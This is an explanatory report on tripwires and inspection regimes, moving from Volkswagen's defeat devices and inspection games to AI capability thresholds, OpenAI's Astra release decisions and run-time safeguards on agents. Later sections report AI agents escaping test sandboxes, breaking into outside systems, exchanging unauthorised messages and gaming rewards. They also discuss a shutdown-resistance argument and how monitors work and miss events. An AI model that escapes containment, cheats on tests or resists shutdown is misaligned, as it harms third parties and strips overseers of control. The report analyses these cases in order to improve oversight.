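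A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced it would screen cars for such software. By early November it had issued a second notice, covering larger diesel engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen then told the agency that all its American cars with these engines had contained the software since 2009.

### On-road tests in Europe

European regulators were already preparing an on-road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars, using data mostly from members of the working group writing the test. On average the cars emitted about seven times the European NOx limit.

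Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads, measured with portable equipment, as well as the laboratory test. The rule extended to all new cars two years later. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later about 1.5 times. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars have since recorded much lower NOx from diesel cars approved under these rules than from those approved just before. Adding the road test thus seems to have cut NOx in a way the laboratory test alone had not, even though the road limit was looser.

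The size of the effect is uncertain. Prosecutions, bad publicity and better catalysts arrived in the same years, and Europe had no group of manufacturers exempt from the new test for comparison. The test's limits are also public. As first adopted, it covered temperatures from −7 to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, so a car could pass and still pollute heavily on colder days or higher roads. Roadside sensors can measure emissions in some of those conditions, and drivers can't easily prepare for the sensors. ICCT (2020) listed undiscovered defeat devices among the things more real-world data might reveal in the United States.

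### A simple inspection game

Game theorists describe such situations as a contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that gains by breaking a rule. In the simplest version, cheating pays when:

gain from cheating > chance of detection × penalty

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies this to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, a passenger gains nothing on average by dodging the fare once inspectors check one journey in 20. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly met this condition. Under the model, fines should cover the full cost of the inspectors, but they covered only about half. One reason he gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, so these passengers were less likely to be caught than the number of checks implied.

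Suppose a factory saves €1,000 on each day that it discharges its waste water unfiltered. The fine is €20,000, and the factory works 250 days a year. If its owners care only about money, they respond to different inspection plans as follows:

| Inspection plan | Days on which the factory filters |
|---|---|
| 12 visits on known dates | 12 |
| 12 visits on known dates, with a limit twice as strict | 12, more thoroughly |
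| 24 visits on known dates | 24 |
| 25 visits, drawn by lot and kept secret | 250 |

With 25 secret visits, the factory has a 10% chance of a €20,000 fine on each day it doesn't filter. The expected fine is €2,000 and skipping the filter saves only €1,000, so the factory filters every day. If the inspection dates are known, a stricter limit raises the factory's costs on those days and changes nothing on the other 238.

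Secrecy can't make up for too few visits. With only 12 visits, the expected fine falls to €960, and the factory gains slightly by never filtering. People don't calculate this finely, so the inspector should aim well above the break-even point.

The chance of detection is the chance of a check multiplied by the chance that the check reveals the violation. If the factory sees the inspector's van at the gate and starts the filter in time on nine visits out of ten, the expected fine in the last row drops from €2,000 to €200. Volkswagen's software reduced the chance that the official test would reveal the violation almost to zero, so doubling the number of such tests, or the fine, would have changed little.

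Volkswagen's penalties show a weakness of the model. The EPA lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, together about $7,300 for each affected car, on top of settlements worth billions more. If cheating saved $300 a car, a detection chance of about 4% would have made it unprofitable on average. The people involved may have thought the chance was smaller. They may also have given little weight to a fine that their employer would pay years later, because a penalty on a company deters its engineers only if somebody inside the company makes it matter to them.

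Inspectors also have to hide when they will run out of visits, because a party that can count the visits will relax after the last one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out how to spread a limited number of visits over time. If the inspector has one visit to use in four weeks, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it, the formula gives each of the first three weeks a 20% chance of a visit and the last week 40%. The inspector tends to hold the visit back because the other side can cheat without risk once it has been used. Von Stengel also shows that an inspector who can commit to a random schedule does better than one who can't, because the inspected party then complies while any visits remain. The inspector can therefore publish the odds, as long as the dates stay secret.

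### Illegal fish in Chile

A field trial tested some of these predictions. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. In 2015 the fisheries authority inspected some street markets on a fixed weekly schedule and others at unpredictable times, and left the rest alone as a comparison. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, sent people posing as shoppers to see whether they could still buy hake.

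Unpredictable inspections lowered the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Predictable inspections lowered it by 6 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. When inspections followed a fixed schedule, vendors tended to move their sales to days and places that inspectors did not visit.

More frequent inspections did no better. Two visits a week reduced sales by 7 points and one visit by 16, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers think each visit also taught vendors what inspectors overlooked. Some vendors began to keep the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected markets were doing one or the other. An official who counted only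 fresh fish on display would have reported a fall of 18 points, although sales of hake in any form had fallen by 13.

The undercover shoppers found the hidden fish because vendors took them for customers. A check under real conditions must therefore look like ordinary business to the inspected party. The trial also told consumers about the ban to reduce demand for hake. This cut sales by about 13 points, and vendors who faced only informed consumers did not hide or freeze any fish.

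### China's stock-market circuit breaker

People can also react to a tripwire without hiding anything. A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to think. China introduced one on 4 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

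The index fell far enough to trigger both halts on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and after the pause it took only a minute or two for the loss to reach 7%. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, saying it had done more harm than good.

The regulator's explanation was a "magnet effect". As the index nears the threshold, more investors hurry to sell before the market closes, which pushes the index closer to the threshold. The 15-minute pause may have made this worse, because everybody then knew that a full closure was only two percentage points away.

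Several studies support the idea. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with and without a breaker. In the model, the breaker makes prices more volatile as they approach it, and so more likely to reach it. Their data fitted this prediction. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts on the two days in January failed to calm the market and added to its volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, on one measure, the pull of individual shares' price ceilings increased sixfold as the index came within 3% of the breaker, but this result comes from a small group of shares.

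There is also evidence against it. Chinese shares kept falling after the breaker was removed and lost more than a fifth of their value that January, so investors had other reasons to sell. A market that has dropped 5% in a few minutes may well drop another 2% without any breaker. In March 2020, American trading halted four times at a 7% fall, and prices did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. An industry working group later judged that the halts had calmed the market, although its members included the exchanges that operate the breaker.

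China's experience covers only two days in one week, which is too little evidence to settle the matter. The breaker probably brought the second halt forward on 7 January, but there is little reason to think it caused the fall. Comparison with the United States suggests that the narrow gap between China's thresholds was the most likely design error. A tripwire with two thresholds needs enough distance between them for the first action to take effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a different remedy, a halt triggered by volatility instead of a price level, which weakens the pull in its model.

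### Passing without anyone meaning to cheat

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, and its software had no innocent purpose. But a product can pass a test and fail in use even if everyone who worked on it was honest. Suppose an engine is too dirty for the road, but each setting has a 5% chance of passing the laboratory test because of some quirk of the procedure. An engineer who tries 20 unrelated settings has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes, and will naturally keep it. Repeated tuning has then selected a setting that suits the test, even though no one tried to cheat.

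The BMW in the West Virginia study stayed close to the limit on the motorway and in the city, but emitted about ten times as much as allowed on the hill road. The official test has no hills, so a manufacturer that tuned its cars to that test would have had no warning of the problem. The measurements can't show whether BMW did this. Before Volkswagen's admission, they also couldn't show that its much larger gap was deliberate. A developer that trains an AI model until it passes a safety test can likewise miss unsafe behaviour outside the test, particularly if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

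Checking a product under real conditions can reveal a gap between its official test results and its actual performance whether or not the gap is deliberate, so an inspector doesn't need to determine the cause first. A fine deters people who know they are cheating, but not an engineer who believes the product is clean. If the law punishes only those who knew, it also gives a company a reason not to measure its products outside the official test. A better rule makes the company responsible for any large gap and requires it to look for one.

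Developers can guard against selection by holding back a second test that they never use for tuning. If the second test has different quirks, the lucky setting that passed the first has only a 5% chance of passing the second. But the second test loses its value if developers use its results to make adjustments. After 14 attempts, a dirty engine has a better than even chance of having passed at least once. Whoever runs the second test should limit the number of attempts, record every failure, and change the conditions before allowing another try.

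## Capability thresholds as gates on AI development and release

Several leading AI developers have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, when a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Like engine makers, AI developers gain by passing their tests, but they have more control over the testing. The developer usually designs the test, runs it, grades the result and decides what the grade means.

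### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it the following year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or development until they are. Karnofsky works through one example:

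1. Name a tripwire capability. Here, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. Test whether a model has this capability or is close to it.
3. If so, require safeguards. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably withholds such advice from a determined user. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can remove the safety training.
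4. If the safeguards aren't ready, halt. The developer should not release or even store the model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

People can accept such a promise even if they disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon also expect the safeguards to come soon, while sceptics expect the promise to require little more than some tests.

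*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing a tripwire capability. The capability should be linked to a plausible threat with very high potential damage, meaning a substantial chance of a loss above $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of one above $100 billion. It should also be one that might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards it requires should be hard to build, because a developer can install easy ones now. Its description should be precise enough to guide the design of a test.

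Karnofsky suggests six candidate tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons (one concerning amateurs, the other state programmes), two for cyberattacks, one for cheap mass persuasion, and one for the automation of AI research. In 2024 he thought the best models were not close to any proposed tripwire. Two years later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity.

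### Choosing a test for a capability

A developer can't directly test for the capability in the weapons example, because the test would produce a weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitute tests, from the most informative to the cheapest.

| Test | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Novices use the model to make and release a real weapon | Whether the model has the capability | Nobody can run it |
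| Novices use the model for a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty | Whether the model probably has the capability | Slow and expensive |
| Novices consult a human expert who plays the part of a future model | Which steps are hardest and where advice helps most | No evidence about any particular model |
| The model answers questions on chemistry and biology | That a model with poor answers is probably far from the capability | Good answers leave the matter open |

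Question-and-answer tests were the most common in 2024. They can show that a weak model lacks a capability, but once models answer the questions well, the developer needs a harder test. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model does well on that test, the developer has no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and should act as though the model has it.

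Testing against the 10% figure could take as few as 29 novices. If all of them attempted the harmless task with the model's help and failed, the developer could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 10%. That result would apply only to the version of the model and the tools they used. A model may do better with different instructions, further training or extra software, so testers have to work hard to get its best performance. It may also do well only because it has memorised similar problems. A reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

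### GPT-6 Astra, from test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also minimize them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The company applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026:

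1. On 7 August OpenAI announced, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
2. OpenAI ran more tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known security flaws, some of which might have been in its training data, so staff built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.
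3. On 1 September the company declared Astra its first Critical model, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
4. It judged the safeguards sufficient for release. They had to cover people who misuse the model and a model that acts without authorisation.
5. On 3 September OpenAI began the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use the strongest cybersecurity functions.

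The first step was well designed because OpenAI acted on doubt without waiting for proof. The fourth step is harder to check because the framework attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize", and the published test results don't provide one. In a test of attempts to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, but somebody still had to judge whether the remaining risk was small enough.

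Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So the people who can overrule the gate are also responsible for the company's revenue, an arrangement that the rules for the solvent tank's override avoided.

### Tests that run out of range

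Astra's perfect score on the first benchmark showed that it could solve even the hardest problems in the test. The score could not show how far Astra's ability exceeded that level, just as a pressure gauge with its needle at the end of the scale can't show how far the pressure exceeds the maximum reading.

The same limit affects a widely used measure of general ability. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By then it had estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

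If a policy set its trigger at 40 hours, the developer therefore could not tell when a model had reached it. A model that could manage 20-hour tasks might score about the same as one that could manage 100-hour tasks. New tasks can extend the range, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. Having three people attempt each of fifty 40-hour tasks would require 6,000 hours, or more than three years of work for one person. A developer therefore needs to commission new tasks well before a model reaches the end of the scale.

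### How early the trigger has to be

A gate also needs the AI equivalent of process safety time, because good safeguards can take months to build. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. If ability grows by regular doublings, the developer can calculate the size of the buffer:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((time to build safeguards + time between tests) ÷ doubling time)

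Suppose ability doubles every four months, safeguards take six months to build, and the developer tests every two months. Ability could double (6 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2 times before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger should be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every three months, the trigger must drop to about a sixth. The test must be able to measure ability at both the trigger and the dangerous level, and the developer needs a larger buffer if ability jumps from one model to the next.

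Developers can have little time to prepare safeguards between one capability threshold and the next. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It declared Astra Critical about seven months later, on 1 September. A developer that started work on its Critical safeguards only in August would have had less than a month before Astra's release.

### Who runs the tests

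Outside organisations do some of the testing. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, lists evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research. But OpenAI decides how the results affect release.

The next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows why a second tester is useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the model's safety report by the commentator thezvi, says OpenAI's own tests found very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. In cybersecurity, UK AISI placed the model at the frontier, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

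These differences show that the choice of tester can change the result, but they don't prove that OpenAI was lenient, since each organisation used its own tests. A gate that relies on one tester is like an interlock with a single sensor. A cautious developer would wait if testers seriously disagreed, much like the railway signals in Gothenburg.

Independence inside the company matters too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, which is a weakness of any gate that depends on an internal team.

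### Changing the rule when it becomes costly

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in the third version, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The news site Semafor reported that the company made the change to avoid slowing development. Under the new policy, Anthropic relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

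The case for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if less careful rivals carry on. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2024, when he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for this situation. A company also misleads people if it leaves a promise in its policy that it would break in a close race.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The main objection is that the exception applies when a pause would matter most. Leading developers are usually close in capability, so each can point to the others to justify continuing. Karnofsky warned in the same primer that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

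Both arguments have merit, and together they are a good reason for a rule that binds all the competitors. Until there is one, a company can at least make its escape clause specific by stating how it measures its lead, who outside the company checks the measurement, and what would bring the pledge back into force.

OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The same article puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives a developer a continuing reason to monitor less. A revision can make a policy stricter, but if a developer changes the rule while a model is waiting for a decision, outsiders can't tell which standard the model had to meet. The developer could avoid this by applying the stricter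 of the old and new rules to any model already under test.

An earlier revision had made OpenAI's gate harder to check. Under the 2023 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, OpenAI had to grade a model's risk again with its safeguards in place and could release the model only if the new grade was "medium" or below. The second version replaced that grade with a judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

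### What the gates of 2026 show

In late September, within weeks of the limits on Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an incident during training on 20 September. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the halt lasted 11 days. According to Bloomberg, the models had no internet access when training resumed.

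OpenAI gave something up when it delayed one flagship model and cancelled another while competing closely with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. These decisions are evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product for safety.

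These delays are weaker evidence about capability thresholds. Astra's Critical rating changed the terms of its release but delayed it by only a few weeks. OpenAI's stated reason for holding back GPT-6.1 was the model's behavior, not a new capability threshold. The September halt in training began with an incident, which suggests the existing checks had missed something. None of these cases tests whether a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

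The public also hears mainly about models that a gate stopped, and seldom learns that a developer wrongly passed a model until something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does disclose that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it was better at respecting restrictions in tests and had other safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but it meant accepting weaker monitoring of a more capable model.

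On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical in cybersecurity. It was the company's first public release at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described stricter procedures. A model now needs a safety review before internal use and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

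A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as American regulators did with Volkswagen. OpenAI, however, also judges its own case. It writes in the document that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. A firmer rule would list the decisions the group must review.

### Whether the trip would come too late

A more fundamental objection applies even if the test is accurate and the developer keeps its promise. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a problem for any plan to measure an AI system's general ability and shut it down if it becomes too capable:

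1. A system with almost any goal can't achieve it once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
2. A more capable system is better at preventing it.
3. The trip acts only when the system has become dangerously capable.
4. By then, the system may be able to stop the trip from working.

An ordinary trip doesn't face this problem, because rising pressure does not make a boiler better able to keep its relief valve shut. The first premise is open to question, though. The argument holds only if the system is inclined to resist as well as able to, and the premise describes a system that consistently pursues a goal. Conitzer himself notes that the goal in a language model's instructions is only one of the things that shape its output.

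One response is to set the threshold low enough that developers can act before the model is able to resist. This buffer fails if, between two tests, the model's ability passes both the threshold and the level at which it can resist. A threshold for cyberattacks needs a particularly large buffer, because a model that can break into well-protected computers may be able to interfere with the computers that control it.

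Another reply is that a gate can apply before there is anything to shut down. If a developer decides not to train a larger model, no system exists that could resist the decision. A gate before training is therefore stronger than one before release, because a model already runs during training and testing. In 2026, some models took unauthorised actions at that stage. However, a gate before training requires the developer to predict the new model's ability from earlier ones.

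Researchers have also tried to design systems that let people switch them off. Conitzer points out that people would still have to recognise when to do so, and might prefer to leave the system on for its benefits.

His own proposal, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is to give the system the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system runs inside two barriers, with an off switch between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the system through to the switch, while the outer one is as strong as possible. A dangerous system therefore switches itself off, while one too weak to reach the switch does the useful work.

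Conitzer shows that this would prevent dangerous systems if four assumptions hold:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to get through the inner barrier.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
- That system immediately uses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If each assumption had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and presents the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make a design foolproof. The last assumption concerns how people respond to a shutdown. A developer might strengthen the inner barrier a little and restart after each shutdown, until the system could no longer reach the switch but could do harm in other ways. The engineer who kept adjusting a dirty engine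 until it passed made the same mistake. A capability gate also depends on this assumption, because it protects nobody if the developer responds to a trip by raising the threshold.

### Enforcement from outside

Karnofsky expected companies to experiment with voluntary commitments first, followed by formal standards and audits, and then by regulation perhaps two years later. By late 2026, parts of all three stages existed at once.

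| Arrangement | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Since August 2026, the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | It does not approve each model before release |
| Illinois law | Audits that developers must undergo | They start only in 2028 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | It is voluntary and has no legal force |
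| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work within the company | The company can withdraw its invitation |

The European powers are the strongest of these. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a model comes too late if the hazard begins during training or the developer has already published the weights.

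The law also uses training compute as a proxy to decide which models to cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, and it is fairly easy to check. However, a smaller model can fall below the threshold and still be dangerous if it was trained more efficiently or gained abilities from later improvements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, uses such compute thresholds, whereas the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Compute thresholds and capability thresholds can miss different dangerous models, which is a good reason to keep both.

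Audits in Illinois could expose a company that skips its own tests. An auditor who only reads documents can confirm that the developer followed its procedure, but one who can rerun the tests, or run different ones without notice, might discover that the procedure misses the hazard.

Embedded evaluators could begin that work sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in September 2026 and committed his company to using them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company can see failed tests and abandoned versions that never appear in a published report, but they may come to depend on the company for access and future work. To act as a gate, they would need the right to publish what they find and a regulator with the power to stop a release while it investigates.

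## Run-time safeguards on AI agents

Developers have to run a model to find out what it can do, so some hazards arise before they decide whether to release it. They often test it as an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Run-time safeguards limit or monitor the agent while it works. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests of their hacking ability.

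### The main layers

| Layer | How it works | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment, or sandbox | The agent runs on a virtual computer walled off from other systems | Harm outside the test |
| Limits on permissions and network access | The agent gets only the accounts, files and connections that its task needs | Damage that spreads when another layer fails |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs check requests and answers and block prohibited ones | Misuse, such as a request for attack software |
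| Activity monitoring | Software examines the agent's actions and its written reasoning | Harmful plans made up of steps that look harmless one at a time |
| Human approval | The agent waits until a person allows a risky action | Mistakes that nobody can undo |
| Shutdown | A person or a program ends the run | Harm that would continue after the other layers have failed |

Sandboxes and permission limits resemble the fixed guards on a machine, which block access without detecting anything. Classifiers and approval steps work like interlocks. Monitoring is an alarm if it alerts a person and a trip if it ends the run itself.

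OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when a model's behaviour is least certain. Once the model is in use, people want the agent to work on their real files, which makes a sandbox less useful. The company then depends more on alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend.

If an agent asked for approval at every step, people would soon agree out of habit, as train drivers did with the vigilance button. OpenAI's coding tool has a mode that asks for approval less often. In this mode, a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

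Monitoring has a similar problem with numbers, because dangerous runs are so rare that most alarms from a single sensitive detector would be false. OpenAI therefore checks activity in stages, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describe:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. Frontier training runs and internal coding agents skip this stage and go straight to the next.
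2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use and looks for deception or unauthorised actions.
3. An investigating model examines suspicious cases in more detail and reconstructs what happened.
4. If the problem may need intervention, the system alerts a person.

OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Any one missed event has only a 5% chance of being in that sample. But if the probes missed 60 events, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, and staff could then learn that the probes had a gap.

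### The incidents of 2026

In July, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied its usual safeguards to the tests and had missed early warnings. It has since tightened isolation, extended monitoring and set clearer rules for stopping a run.

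Anthropic ran cybersecurity evaluations in a sandbox built by an outside firm, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies for leaving internet access open, which let Anthropic's models get into three organisations' systems. Anthropic added monitors that can block an action in real time and wrote rules for outside testers. While gathering records for an independent review in August, it found a fourth case, from January.

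Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Reuters.

OpenAI's new monitors caught the September incident that led the company to halt training. The incident began when a network configuration error let a research model reach the internet.

OpenAI also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, after failures that its existing tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, it added monitors that examine whole sequences of actions and gave users more control (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI, 2026).

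| Incident | Time to detection | Time from detection to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | 8 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began | 2 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Up to about three months | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth case | About seven months | A few weeks |
| OpenAI, September | 15 minutes | About a week |

Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the July incident, and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The table therefore omits incidents that nobody has looked for. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

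### Which design decisions went wrong

Most of the errors that the companies admit correspond to the decisions an engineer makes about any tripwire.

| Decision | Admitted error |
|---|---|
| What to measure | OpenAI monitored many training runs and coding agents, but not the tests in which the July incident happened |
| Where to set the threshold | An alert on 27 June reached OpenAI's staff, who advised that the run did not need to stop |
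| Who may override the safeguard | Both companies ran the tests without their usual safeguards and put too little in their place |
| How to test it | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular made sure that the test machines were cut off from the internet |
| How to keep it independent | OpenAI gave many supposedly separate agents the same login to one shared service |
| None of these | Training had rewarded cheating; some test tasks may have had no solution; a team's warning did not reach the people in charge of security; instructions told Claude that it had no internet access |

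The safeguards were missing because of an authorised override, which had a good purpose. A test with every safeguard active measures the safeguards as well as the model, so it can't show what the model can do. But a monitor that only watches doesn't lower the model's score, so OpenAI could have left its monitors on while it switched off the classifiers that block answers. It had concentrated monitoring on internal use and frontier training, which it says it considered the riskiest work. As with the medical rules at Waterfall, confidence in one safeguard had probably made another seem less necessary. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

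The alert of 27 June is the clearest case of people failing to stop a run after a tripwire worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the alert to a hacking test and found that its agents were using the shared service to exchange messages, but the staff let the run continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. The tests resumed two days later, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

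OpenAI staff are now expected to pause an activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule that the bridge crew on Deepwater Horizon did not have.

The account of these warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's report. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but at OpenAI's request they examined only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after the missed warnings. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader, covering records from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information.

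A review of the safeguards alone could easily have missed the errors in the last row of the table, because several of them increased the number of demands. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. Even so, removing tasks that nobody can complete would have had little downside and given the agents less reason to look for a way out.

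Anthropic found similar defects in its training environments. During a freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives.

To measure the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulated tests, the model left its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that such training can produce dangerous behaviour, but flawed environments made up a much smaller share of ordinary training, so it remains unclear how much they contributed to the behaviour in the actual incidents.

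### One testing firm as a common cause

The same outside firm, Irregular, built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's cases. We don't know what share of Anthropic's hacking tests Irregular built, so we can't tell whether its tests were less safe than others. But a developer that uses one firm for many tests can repeat the same mistake in all of them, and Irregular also tests models for OpenAI.

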